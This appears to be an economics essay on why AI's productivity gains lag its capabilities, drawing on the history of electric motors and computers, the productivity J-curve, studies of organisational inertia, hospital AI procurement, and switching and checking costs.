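| Year | Electric motors' share of capacity for driving machinery | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Electric motors grew from a quarter to more than half of factories' power capacity between 1909 and 1919, but output per hour rose by only 12%. It rose by 72% in the following decade. Output per unit of capital also began to rise, after falling for forty years. According to the guide to David's paper, part of the earlier weakness came from factories that added motors but kept their old engines and belts as idle capacity, so they were paying for two systems.

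The guide also reports that annual productivity growth in manufacturing was about 5 percentage points higher in the 1920s than in the 1910s, and that David linked about half of the increase to electric motors. This link is a correlation across industries, and those that installed many motors may also have been modernising in other ways. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, likewise connect the surge to a new kind of factory built around electricity, which saved both capital and labour.

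Most of the delay made sense to the people responsible for it. Unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. Few owners would write off a steam plant that still worked, so unit drive spread more easily through new buildings. The best electric factories therefore appeared first in growing industries such as tobacco and transport equipment. Manufacturers also had to adapt their machines to take individual motors, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had done so for only 30% of their products.

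Cheap electricity from outside suppliers was also slow to arrive. As late as 1909, factories generated their own power for 64% of their motor capacity. Many owners lacked the expertise to convert to electric motors. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and do the engineering and installation for free. It wanted to sell electricity, and a factory that installed motors badly would gain little from them.

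### Computers and the Solow paradox

The Solow paradox, named after Robert Solow's 1987 remark about computers, is the combination of rapid technical progress and weak productivity growth. *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that American output per hour grew by only 0.83% a year from 1988 to 1996, 2.25 percentage points slower than between 1950 and 1972. Economists had three explanations. Some thought the statistics missed the gains, some thought enthusiasts had oversold computers, and others, including David, expected a long and costly transition. People make all three arguments about AI today.

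David also discussed the economist Daniel Sichel's simpler explanation, that computers were still a small part of the economy. Sichel's figures imply that hardware and software together added only about 0.26 percentage points to annual growth between 1987 and 1993. David accepted that this might be right but objected that it didn't explain why the rest of productivity growth had collapsed. Sichel's point also applies well to AI, because Americans still use it in few of their working hours.

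Computers did raise productivity growth after two decades, but the faster growth lasted only about a decade. In the data that Brynjolfsson and colleagues use, total factor productivity grew by 1.63% a year from 1995 to 2004 and then by only 0.40% a year from 2005 to 2017. This makes the precedent less encouraging than the usual account suggests. David had warned in 2000 that the gains were not assured, and that firms might spend heavily on ways of working that they later had to abandon.

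### The productivity J-curve

The productivity J-curve is a pattern in which measured productivity first dips, then rises, as firms build assets that the statistics do not count. National accounts record computer purchases as investment, but they mostly miss the weeks employees spend learning a new system and the value of a better procedure.

Suppose a bookkeeping firm has 100 employees who each bill clients $100,000 a year. It assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI. For two years they clean up client records, decide which entries a person must check, and train their colleagues. The firm still pays 100 people but bills $9 million a year instead of $10 million. When the ten return to client work, the new system lets everyone bill 10% more.

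| | Billings per employee | Output per employee, counting the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Before | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Years 1 and 2 | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| From year 3 | $110,000 | $110,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 10%, then jumps by 22%. But if the new system is worth the $2 million of billings the firm gave up to build it, the firm was just as productive in the first two years as before, and part of its output was an asset that nobody recorded. The jump in year 3 then overstates the productivity gain, because the extra billings look like better use of the same resources but are the return on that $2 million asset. The extra billings make up for the lost ones in two years, so the redesign was a good decision even while measured productivity was down.

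For the whole economy, Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive a formula for the growth that the statistics miss. With one type of equipment, it reduces to

missed growth = u × s × (g_I − g_K)

Here u is the value of uncounted assets that firms build for each dollar they spend on the equipment, s is that spending as a share of measured output, g_I is the growth rate of the spending, and g_K is the growth rate of the capital stock. If firms build $9 of uncounted assets per dollar, spend 1% of output on the equipment, and increase that spending by 15% a year while capital grows by 5%, measured growth is 0.9 percentage points too low. Once spending and capital grow at the same rate, the error is zero, however large the uncounted assets are. Later, when capital grows faster than spending, measured growth is too high.

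Investors value each dollar of firms' research and development at roughly two to three dollars, which suggests that firms build substantial other assets around it. But firms have invested in research steadily for decades, so leaving out those assets hardly affects measured productivity growth.

Estimating u is hard because nobody records the assets, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues use stock market values. If companies with more computers are worth much more than their recorded assets, the difference may be the value of the training and procedures that came with the computers. Earlier research had associated each dollar of computer capital with about $12 of market value, though with a wide margin of error. In their 2018 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues assumed $10, of which $9 would be uncounted. Under that assumption, true productivity at the start of 2017 was 18.2% above the official level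 after adjusting for software, and 4.4% above it after adjusting for hardware. The published article, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), gives a combined figure of 15.9% by the end of 2017.

This is a large correction to the level of productivity but a small one to its recent growth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the gap at 11.3% at the end of 2004 in a revised version of the working paper, so it widened by only about 0.3 percentage points a year over the next 13 years. That is far too little to explain why growth slowed after 2004. In the 2018 draft, the adjustment made the slowdown look worse, because the statistics had missed more growth during the boom than after it.

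The same reasoning limits how much official statistics could understate growth from AI now. On Goldman Sachs's figures, AI hardware investment has risen by about 0.5% of American GDP a year since 2022. If each dollar of hardware came with one dollar of uncounted assets, the statistics might understate growth by up to half a percentage point. If it came with nine, they would understate growth by nearly 5 points, and true productivity growth would be close to 7% a year, which is hard to believe. The old ratio probably doesn't apply to AI, because much of the hardware sits in data centres belonging to a few technology companies, while the redesign has to happen at their customers.

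Working hours also suggest that a J-curve could plausibly be hiding a few tenths of a percentage point of growth but is unlikely to be hiding a boom. For it to hide one point of growth every year, firms would have to move a further 1% of all working hours into building uncounted assets each year. After four years that would be 4% of all hours, or nearly two-thirds of the time Americans now spend using generative AI.

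### Evidence from firms that use AI

Some firms have certainly gone through a dip, as Ricoh did with its insurance claims. The question is how common this is.

Kikuchi (2026), in *The Innovation Tax*, claims to find a dip across American banking. The study covers 809 financial institutions from 2018 to 2025 and counts a bank as an adopter if its regulatory filings mention generative AI. It compares adopters with a weighted mix of other banks that resembled them before ChatGPT's release. Return on equity, which is profit as a percentage of shareholders' capital, fell by 4.28 percentage points more at the adopters than at the comparison banks. The difference was 5.17 points for smaller banks and 1.29 for larger ones, although Kikuchi had predicted that larger banks would suffer more because they have more old systems to connect.

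Kikuchi interprets this as the first half of a J-curve, but profits would also have fallen if the banks had wasted their money. The corresponding fall in profit was 0.46% of assets, or $46 million a year for a bank with $10 billion in assets, which also seems far too large to be explained by spending on generative AI. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023 and several regional banks failed, so the adopters' profits may have fallen for reasons unrelated to AI.

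If the need for complementary investment delays adoption, firms that have already invested in their organisation should adopt AI sooner. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares American public companies that had bought ChatGPT Enterprise with almost 12,000 that had no identifiable account. The buyers were larger and more valuable, and they spent relatively more on research and on selling, general and administrative costs. Economists often use this last category, which includes management and training, as a rough measure of investment in the organisation.

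This is only a correlation. Companies with big research budgets may employ more people whose work suits a chatbot, or OpenAI's sales staff may approach them first. Some of the companies without an account surely use a competitor's product. The researchers are OpenAI employees and two academics the company paid as contractors, although the finding does little to make the product look good.

Their usage data also show that use kept growing after companies bought the software. Among companies that had adopted ChatGPT Enterprise by June 2025, the text it generated rose roughly fourfold by March 2026. Firms may have been learning where AI helps, as the complementary-investment explanation predicts, but they may also have bought more licences or started asking for longer documents. Early-career employees sent many more messages than senior ones, so people with little authority to redesign jobs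 do much of the experimenting.

Better causal evidence comes from remote work. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (Schubert, 2026) proposes that adopting one technology leaves a firm with skills and systems that make the next one cheaper to adopt. A firm that let its staff work from home during the pandemic had to put its files online, secure remote access and hire people who could run these systems. AI tools need much of the same groundwork.

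Technically minded firms might take to both remote work and AI, so a simple comparison would be misleading. Schubert therefore looks at firms that came under pressure to offer remote work because other employers in the same labour markets were likely to offer it, not because of their own enthusiasm for technology. He estimates that a 10-percentage-point increase in the remote share of a firm's hiring in 2021–22 raised the share of its job advertisements mentioning generative AI in 2023–24 by 0.4 percentage points. When he compares occupations within the same firm, the estimate is 0.7 points.

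The estimate is causal only if pressure from other employers affected AI hiring through remote work alone. News of AI may also spread faster in places where many employers offer remote work, and Schubert's controls for industry and earlier technology hiring reduce that worry without removing it. The effect was also much larger at firms that later ordered staff back to the office, which suggests that some firms turned to AI because remote work was going badly rather than because it had prepared them well. Job advertisements record only what a firm says it wants from new staff, so the study can't show whether the groundwork made anyone more productive.

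### Whether AI should take as long as electricity

AI has spread faster than electric motors did, partly because nobody has to rewire a building to use it. Motors took about 16 years from their first use in a factory to reach just under 5% of the capacity for driving machinery. Generative AI reached 6% of American working hours in less than four years. If the forty-year wait between the first power stations and the productivity surge shrank in the same proportion, AI's productivity surge would come in the early 2030s. This estimate is crude because working hours and motor capacity measure different things, but it suggests why a forty-year delay would be surprising.

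Easy access alone is not enough, however, because access was only part of what held electricity back. Half of factory drive was already electric by about 1919, but the main gains were still to come because owners had yet to rearrange the work. Rearranging work around AI should be cheaper in one respect, as an insurer can change its approval rules without putting up a new building. But buildings eventually wear out, and their owners then have to reconsider how they work. According to the guide to David's paper, he warned that a firm's procedures and records don't wear out, so time alone never forces anyone to replace them.

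Unit drive spread in large part through new factories, and AI may spread through new firms in the same way. Kim and Koning, cited by Chatterji and colleagues, found that start-ups built around AI are smaller and have flatter hierarchies than comparable firms. If such start-ups also prove more productive, the wait for AI's economic effects will depend partly on how quickly they can take customers from older firms.

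### What would count against the J-curve

The J-curve can be used to excuse almost any disappointment. The bookkeeping firm's billings in the first two years would have looked the same if its redesign had failed. No result could contradict the J-curve if low productivity is taken as proof of investment and high productivity as proof that the investment paid off.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if spending on a technology doesn't lead firms to build valuable uncounted assets, it isn't a general-purpose technology at that time. But they infer those assets from share prices, which assumes that investors are right. In a stock-market bubble, enthusiasm for AI would look the same as useful training and well-designed procedures. A better test would be to ask firms how many hours their staff spend redesigning work. If the answer were close to zero, there would be almost no hidden investment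 that could pay off later.

The history of electricity suggests a more demanding test. Manufacturers were reporting gains of 20% to 30% by 1901, some twenty years before the surge in the national figures. That delay was largely the time it took other firms to convert, and a firm that had converted didn't need decades to find out whether it had worked. So firms that reorganised around AI in 2023 or 2024 should pull ahead of similar firms within a few years. If they are no more productive than those firms by the end of the decade, the J-curve will have failed as an explanation for AI's delayed effects. The explanation would also be weakened if firms that only handed out licences gained just as much, since the reorganisation would then have been unnecessary.

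One existing survey result fits the theory badly. A firm in the middle of a serious redesign should notice a dip in productivity, yet nearly nine in ten of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed had noticed no effect. They could have missed small dips, but it seems more likely that most of their firms have bought AI without redesigning much of their work around it. The J-curve can't explain why a firm hasn't started making profitable changes.

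## Institutional inertia: why organisations leave gains untaken

Institutional inertia occurs when an organisation's structure, incentives or rules keep it from making a change that would benefit it as a whole. It could explain why a firm never starts a profitable redesign. An experiment with Pakistani football makers shows that inertia can keep firms from using an improvement that costs them almost nothing. The evidence on AI is weaker. It shows that some of the same mechanisms operate when people work with AI, but not how much of the capability overhang they explain.

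### What counts as inertia

Inertia, strictly defined, is an organisation's failure to make a change that would benefit it even after allowing for the expense, effort and risk. People often use the word for any slow adoption, which makes it useless as an explanation. The strict definition excludes investments that would cost more than they return, justified caution and tools that don't work, although each can be hard to tell apart from inertia in practice.

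Suppose an insurer could redesign its claims handling for $2 million and save $600,000 a year. If the new system would last ten years, the insurer should go ahead. If the head of claims refuses anyway, because she changes jobs every two years and her bosses would judge her on the cost alone, her refusal is inertia. But if the system would be obsolete after three years, refusing would be sound, because the savings would come to only $1.8 million.

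Caution is justified when the likely harm outweighs the likely gain. Suppose AI would save an insurer $30 on each claim but wrongly reject some valid ones, at an average cost of $20,000 each in legal fees and compensation. If it wrongly rejected one claim in 500, the errors would cost $40 per claim and the insurer should wait, but at one in 5,000 they would cost $4 and it should go ahead. An insurer that doesn't know its error rate is being careful if it is running a test to find out, but it is showing inertia if it has put off the test for two years because no department will pay for it.

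A tool can also be useless even if it usually gives the right answer. If AI handles 80% of an insurer's claims correctly but the staff can't tell which 80%, they have to check every file and may save no time. Staff who refused to use it would look stubborn but be right. Not using the tool would be inertia if the insurer's records could show in advance which claims AI would get right, but the department that holds the records wouldn't share them.

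### A cheaper way to make footballs

Economists can rarely prove inertia because they seldom know whether a firm would have gained from a technology it turned down. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues avoided this problem in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (2014) by inventing the technology themselves.

Sialkot, a city in Pakistan, makes about 40% of the world's footballs. Workers there cut the panels of each ball from sheets of artificial leather, using a press and a metal cutter called a die. Researchers designed a die that fits more pentagonal panels onto each sheet. They conservatively estimate that it lowers total costs by about 1%, which would raise profits by more than a tenth because the average profit margin was 8%. The die was worth $300 and required very little change to the rest of the work.

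In May 2012 the researchers gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms, gave $300 in cash to another 18, and gave nothing to 79. They expected the 35 to adopt it quickly and planned to study how it spread to the others. After 15 months, only five of the 35 had used it to make more than 1,000 balls. One large firm that had received nothing had also adopted the die and bought 32 of them.

Owners who hadn't adopted the die most often said that their cutters were unwilling to use it. More than 90% of firms paid cutters purely by the piece, and the die slowed them down while they were learning, so they would lose wages while the owner kept the savings on material. Some workers told owners that the die didn't save money. The firm that bought 32 dies was unusual in paying a monthly salary with a performance bonus.

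In September 2013 the researchers tested this explanation with a second experiment, on 31 of the firms that had received the die. In a random half, they explained the conflict of interest to the owner and offered one cutter $150 and one printer $120, about a month's wages each. To earn the money, the workers had to show the owner within a month that they could use the die. The other firms got a reminder and the offer of another demonstration. Each group contained 13 firms that had not yet adopted the die. Five of them adopted it in the bonus group, and none did in the other group. The two bonuses totalled $270, while the die would have saved the median firm $493 a month.

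The result is statistically significant but depends on only five firms. Owners in the bonus group also heard an explanation that the others did not, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the explanation. J-PAL's *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, a summary of the study, argues that the bonuses were too small to have worked simply as a subsidy. Five of the 13 owners turned the offer down, although it would have cost them nothing.

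It is also unclear why the owners hadn't paid such a bonus themselves. They may not have thought of it, or they may have expected that changing anyone's pay would cause too much trouble. If it would have, leaving the die unused was closer to a sensible decision than to inertia. But such trouble seems unlikely at the firms where a single payment, smaller than one month's savings from the die, was enough to get it used. In the published version, Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017) conclude that nearly all the firms would have gained from the die.

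Piece rates might have the opposite effect with AI. A claims handler paid per file would welcome a tool that made the work faster, while one on a salary would gain little from it. But firms considering AI probably do share the Sialkot owners' reliance on information from people who stand to lose, as when an insurer asks its claims handlers whether AI could settle claims.

### How AT&T replaced its telephone operators

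AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, seems to be an extreme case of inertia. Its operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch in 1889, but AT&T didn't install its first dial telephones until 1919 or replace its last manual exchange until 1978. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) try to explain why AT&T took so long even though it had plenty of capital, made its own equipment and had studied the new switches for years.

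Much of the early delay was sensible. In pilot tests in the early 1900s, automatic equipment saved little money and gave no better service than operators. By 1917 it had improved enough for AT&T to recommend it for large cities, where its engineers expected to need 70% to 80% fewer operators.

The other obstacle was that most of the business depended on the operators. They timed calls for billing, looked up numbers and helped when a connection failed. Callers in large cities asked for an exchange by name, which nobody could dial until AT&T put letters next to the numbers. AT&T also had to issue new telephones and directories, teach the public to dial, and persuade the managers of its regional companies, who doubted that the equipment was reliable or would save money. Inertia may explain some of the time it took to persuade them.

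Feigenbaum and Gross capture this dependence in a model where each of a firm's activities combines a task of its own with one shared task, such as connecting calls. In simplified form, the running cost of an activity is

cost = 1 − (α/2) × (number of its two tasks that are automated) − β (only if both tasks use the same technology)

Here α is the saving from automating both tasks, and β is the benefit of having them match. If α is 0.20 and β is 0.15, the activity costs 0.85 when people do everything. Automating only the shared task raises the cost to 0.90, because the two tasks no longer fit together. Automating both lowers it to 0.65, but the firm then has to pay for all the new equipment at once. The firm is therefore right not to automate only the shared task, and it may have to put off automating both until the equipment gets cheaper. The imaginary claims office has much the same problem,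 because faster drafting there only lengthened the supervisor's queue.

After 1919, telephone exchanges were slow to automate mainly because automation paid much better in big cities. An exchange with 1,000 subscribers has about 500,000 possible connections, and one with 10,000 has about 50 million, so the cost of manual switching rose faster than the city grew. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the study had converted at least partly, compared with 31% of those ranked 101st to 500th and 7% of the smaller ones. Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to automate and Australia from 1912 to 1991, although the state ran the telephones in both countries.

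AT&T's ninety years are therefore weak evidence of inertia as strictly defined, and much better evidence that one narrow task can be hard to automate when many others depend on it.

### Workers and managers who would lose

Workers may avoid AI because using it makes them look bad, even when it improves their work. Almog (2026) tested this in *Barriers to AI Adoption* by hiring 450 American freelancers to sort images into categories. Each worker gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change the answer. An evaluator's ratings would help decide which 30% of the workers got a second job at double the pay.

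When the evaluator could see only their accuracy, workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases. When the evaluator could also see how often they had switched, the rate fell to 26.2%, and accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. The workers knew the evaluator had been told to consider only how accurate they would be in the second job, so they were giving up accuracy to avoid looking dependent on AI. Their fear was reasonable, because when Almog later put returning workers in the evaluator's role, they penalised three extra uses of AI slightly more heavily than one wrong answer.

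This meets the strict definition of inertia, since the employer would have got better work if it hadn't displayed the information. But the job took half an hour, and a 14% fall in reliance on AI is too small to explain why most American employees don't use it in a normal week.

Managers can also hold AI back, because they decide how their teams work. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) showed each of about 2,000 American and British managers one of three two-minute videos. Managers who watched a summary of evidence that AI displaces workers were 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations less willing to adopt or promote it than those who watched a neutral video. That difference puts about two-thirds of them below the neutral group's average. A video about AI's productivity benefits had no significant effect on average, probably because most of the managers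 already believed in those benefits.

The managers answered right after watching the video, so the effect may fade, and they may not act on their stated intentions. Self-interest may not fully explain the effect, because the video also made managers think that AI had fewer benefits and more risks, and a manager who believes that could oppose AI for the good of the firm.

Tying budgets to headcount would give managers a further reason to resist. If a department head's pay and influence depend on having 40 staff and a tool lets 30 people do the work, she loses a quarter of her department while the savings go to the finance director. Merritt and colleagues' finding that the video about job losses had a larger effect on managers who had been planning to hire fits this explanation. But the video also made managers less inclined to hire, which would be surprising if they were trying to protect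 large departments. The study didn't cover how firms set budgets, so the headcount explanation is plausible but poorly tested.

### Time savings that employees keep

An employee who saves time with AI may have good reason not to mention it. If a claims handler finishes at three o'clock and tells her supervisor, she may get more files, or the office may decide it needs one fewer handler. Atkin and colleagues cite an old version of this argument from economics, that workers on piece rates hide faster methods because their employer would cut the rate.

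Interviews suggest that many people don't consider it dishonest to stay silent about using AI. *The Fabricated Front* (2026) reports that workplaces usually treat the finished product as proof that someone did the work, so workers who produced the same thing with less effort could call it efficiency. They were more careful where they had to sound like themselves or defend the work as their own. In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of freelancers, 16 workers (39%) told clients about using AI only if asked, and three would not disclose it at all. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) cites research in which people reported up to 40% less use for themselves than for others.

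The interview studies are small and rely on what people choose to admit, so they can't show how common hiding is. Where it happens, colleagues don't learn what works, and the firm can't reorganise around a saving it doesn't know about. Hiding could also partly explain why workers report time savings that most executives don't notice. A salaried employee who does eight hours' work in six still benefits, even though the employer's sales per employee haven't changed.

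### Approval, liability and professional rules

Approval can take a long time even after an organisation has decided to buy and found the money. In June 2023, NHS England announced a fund that has put £21 million into AI for chest X-rays and scans, according to *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics*. The organisers expected contracts by November 2023. But *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* reports that the three hospital networks evaluators followed most closely signed theirs in March, May and September 2024. By June 2025 the tools were working in 43 of the 66 NHS trusts involved.

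An overrun of four to ten months doesn't prove inertia, because the timetable may have been unrealistic and some of the time may have gone on checks that protect patients. Evidence on whether such tools make diagnosis more accurate is mixed, so patients may not have lost much by waiting. But the main problem can't have been a lack of money or official enthusiasm.

Unclear liability can stop a project. Peck (2026) reports in *AI's anti-change agents* that some companies are putting off major changes because of security concerns. Banks, for example, worry about hacks, or about having to pay when an AI agent uses a customer's account to buy something the customer doesn't want. Rob Hornby, who co-runs the consulting firm AlixPartners, told Peck that anyone who fears being liable "is just stopping the activity".

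Each bank may be right to refuse purchases by AI agents. If it would earn 10 cents on each one and lose an average of 20 cents to disputes, refusing saves it money, even if customers would have valued the convenience at a dollar. The loss then falls on people outside the bank, and a clear law on who pays for disputed purchases could do more to end the delay than any change within the bank. The refusal would count as inertia only if the bank ignored a profitable way to limit the risk, such as a cap on what an agent may spend.

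Professional rules can cause a similar delay. If the law requires a doctor to authorise every repeat prescription, AI can prepare the requests, but the clinic can still issue only as many prescriptions as its doctors have time to approve. A clinic that obeys the law isn't showing inertia, because it would gain little by breaking it. Any inertia would lie with the legislature or professional body that keeps the rule, perhaps to protect patients, the profession's income, or both.

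Regulation can encourage automation as well as slow it down. AT&T needed regulators' approval to change its prices, and it had to defend the loss of operators' jobs at hearings in Congress. But its regulators based the prices it could charge partly on how much capital it had invested, which gave it a reason to buy expensive switches.

### Executives' accounts and consultants' surveys

Executives and consultants often blame organisations for AI's small effects. Peck attended a private dinner for heads of human resources, where one described inheriting a $10 million AI bill with no clear explanation of what the spending had achieved. Others thought entire workflows might need to be redesigned. Brian Elliott, who works with the consulting firm that hosted the dinner, told Peck that individuals report gains while their companies see hardly any results. He added that AI has sped up writing code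 but not deciding what to do with it.

These accounts usefully describe what managers are struggling with, but they don't separate inertia from other causes. An unexplained $10 million bill could mean that the company failed to reorganise, or that it bought something it didn't need. Many of the people who give these accounts also sell help with reorganising. AI companies have reasons to blame the customer too. Peck quotes Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, which names "the natural resistance to change within organizations" as an obstacle to the company's growth.

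Costa (2026) argues in *The Deployment Wall* that organisational friction, rather than model quality, is the main reason about 95% of corporate generative AI pilots have no measurable effect on profit. The 95% figure comes from an MIT project that drew on 150 interviews, about 350 survey responses and 300 deployments. Costa, who works for the technology services company HCLTech, describes each pilot as passing through six stages, including integration, governance and the redesign of work. Moderate losses at each stage leave few survivors. If 60% of pilots got through each stage, fewer than 5% would complete all six, whether the losses came from office politics or from models that made too many mistakes. Costa labels the stage figures as illustrative, so they can't show which cause is responsible.

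Surveys of successful companies have a different problem, which is that the success may have come before the practices credited with it. *The paradox at the core of the AI revolution* (Gordon, 2026), a commentary by Ming Lu of the investment firm KKR, cites McKinsey's finding that only 6% of organisations attribute more than 5% of their operating profit to AI. Those organisations are three times as likely as others to have redesigned whole workflows, and Lu concludes that the rest have an organisational problem. But a company has more reason to redesign its work around AI if AI already works well there. The answers are also self-reported, and McKinsey sells advice on redesign.

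### When delay protects patients

Hospitals have sometimes adopted AI too early. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can kill within days, and doctors often struggle to recognise it in time. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Epic reported that its sepsis model scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a standard measure of accuracy, the chance that the model ranks a patient with sepsis above one without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found a score of 0.63. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. It raised an alert for 18% of all patients, and only about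 one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

The two scores differ partly because of how Epic defined its target. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict cases doctors had already noticed rather than the missed cases hospitals needed help with.

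Wider evidence supports the Michigan result. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined three studies of the sepsis model covering more than 900,000 patients and found an average score of 0.65, with individual hospitals ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. Epic's model for predicting patient deterioration did better, scoring 0.79, almost exactly what the company had reported. A hospital couldn't have known beforehand which product to trust, so one that insisted on testing the sepsis model itself before using it was right to wait.

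Epic released a better version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found that the new version scored 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems and beat the old one there on every measure. It still needs care, because when it is set to catch 60% of cases, 74% to 87% of its alerts are false. As of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version. Some may have been testing the new one first, but inertia can also keep organisations using a bad tool long after a better one is available.

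Epic's first model was a fairly simple statistical formula, so its failure is weak evidence of how accurate a frontier model would be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which covers general-purpose AI, notes that these systems diagnose more accurately than doctors in some simulations, but judges that they lack the reliability and consistency needed for use with real patients. It also warns that AI often does worse in real conditions than in tests.

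That judgement seems too sweeping for tools that only advise a clinician. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a language model that advised clinicians during real appointments at 15 clinics run by Penda. Across 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment than those without it, and safety reports contained no case in which its advice actively caused harm. The researchers attribute the success partly to the way the clinics introduced the tool. A mistaken suggestion does less damage when a clinician can reject it, so an adviser doesn't need to be as reliable as a system that treats patients by itself.

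Hospitals can often find out whether a tool works without putting anyone at risk. At the sites that Wong and colleagues studied, the old model kept calculating scores in the background after the new one had taken over the alerts. A hospital could run any new tool in the background for a few months and compare its predictions with what happened to the patients. Caution justifies waiting for the results of such a test, but not failing to run one.

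## Switching costs and the reasons to wait

A switching cost is a one-off cost of moving from one product or way of working to another. A well-run firm may know that AI would help it but still wait, because switching is expensive or because it expects switching to be cheaper next year. Both can be sensible reasons to delay, so neither counts as inertia. Moving from an old way of working to AI is often expensive, but moving from one AI model to another usually costs little. This weakens the case for waiting, which can justify a delay of some months but probably not several years.

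### What counts as a switching cost

Economists mostly use the term "switching cost" for choices between sellers. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) explains that a customer faces one when changing sellers would mean repeating an investment that works only with the current seller. The investment may be in equipment, a business relationship or learning to use the product. A customer has learning costs once for each product, but transactional costs recur with every move. An insurer whose staff know two AI systems can switch between them without further training, but if each move requires a new contract and a security review, it bears those costs every time.

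Switching costs are hard to observe, so researchers often infer them from customers' reluctance to switch. One study that Farrell and Klemperer cite found that households behaved as if changing their brand of breakfast cereal cost $3.43, more than the price of any brand. Switching cereals takes almost no learning, so the estimate presumably includes habit and other reasons for staying with a brand.

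Switching costs also give sellers power. If changing supplier would cost an insurer $20,000, its current supplier can charge almost $20,000 more than a competitor without losing the insurer's business. In the simplest model, sellers compete this advantage away by offering new customers a discount of the same size. Farrell and Klemperer doubt that real markets usually work this well, and a buyer who shares that doubt has a reason to wait before committing to an AI supplier.

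They also use the term for the start-up cost of a first purchase, which they say is typically at least as large as the cost of changing brands. With AI, the start-up cost is often far larger.

### Moving from one model to another

Evans writes in *How will OpenAI compete?* that about half a dozen organisations offer frontier models with roughly equal abilities, and that they overtake one another every few weeks. A firm that builds a product on one of these models sends requests to it over the internet, and the product's users don't know or care whose model it is.

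An insurer that wants to change models could run 500 settled claims through the new one and have staff compare the results with the original decisions. At ten minutes a claim and $60 an hour, the comparison would cost about $5,000. Evans bases his case on how the products work and has no figures on how often firms change models.

Switching suppliers could become harder as firms rely more on agents. Firms may need to rewrite reusable instructions and connections to company data for another supplier's product. Evans thinks a chatbot's memory of past conversations also makes users more likely to stay. A change can take years where mistakes are dangerous, as it did at the hospitals that kept Epic's old sepsis model.

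### Moving to AI from an older way of working

Before the insurer can use AI for whole claims, it has to connect it to its systems of record, the databases that hold the official version of each policy and claim. It also has to merge duplicate customer records, fill in missing dates, and decide which files the AI may open for whom. A handler who isn't allowed to see medical records shouldn't be able to get them through a chatbot. Costa cites evidence that most corporate connections to generative AI lack single sign-on, the system that normally confirms who an employee is. He also reports that assembling clean, properly restricted data routinely takes more effort than any other part of a deployment.

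A hypothetical budget shows how these costs might add up, and how much a better generation of AI might reduce them.

| One-off cost | Now | With the next generation |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting systems of record | $200,000 | $40,000 |
| Cleaning data | $120,000 | $30,000 |
| Access rights and security review | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Retraining staff | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| Running old and new side by side | $100,000 | $40,000 |
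| Testing the output before launch | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | $600,000 | $200,000 |

Some of this spending, such as cleaning up records, is also complementary investment because it stays useful for years, but running two systems side by side has no lasting benefit. The costs should fall at different rates. A model that can operate the insurer's existing software might need fewer custom connections, but managers would still have to decide who may see which information.

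Few companies publish figures like these. Ricoh's bill for consultants was close to the total in the example, and its monthly AI fees overtook that bill within three months. The fees aren't a switching cost, because Ricoh pays them for as long as it uses the system. The best-documented case of how long switching takes is the NHS programme for chest scans, which took two years to get working tools into about two-thirds of its trusts.

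### The cost of checking

After switching to AI, people still have to check what it produces. Unlike the switching cost of testing before launch, this work continues for as long as they use the tool, and it can determine whether switching is worthwhile. In *The Directions of Technical Change*, Koren, Bárány and Wohak (2026) model a worker who uses an AI tool only when it raises their output. Supervising the tool takes some of the worker's time and attention, so even a tool that is good at a task may not be worth using.

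For a single claims decision, the time needed with AI is roughly

time with AI = time to give instructions + time to check + (share of drafts rejected × time to do the work by hand)

A new claims handler might need 30 minutes to write a decision by hand. With AI, she spends 3 minutes giving it the file and 12 checking the draft, and one draft in five is so poor that she has to start again by hand. She therefore needs 21 minutes on average and saves 9. An experienced colleague writes the same decision by hand in 15 minutes. If his checking takes as long as hers, he needs 18 minutes on average with AI, 3 more than without it. Even if only one draft in 20 were bad, he would still lose a little time because he would have to check every draft.

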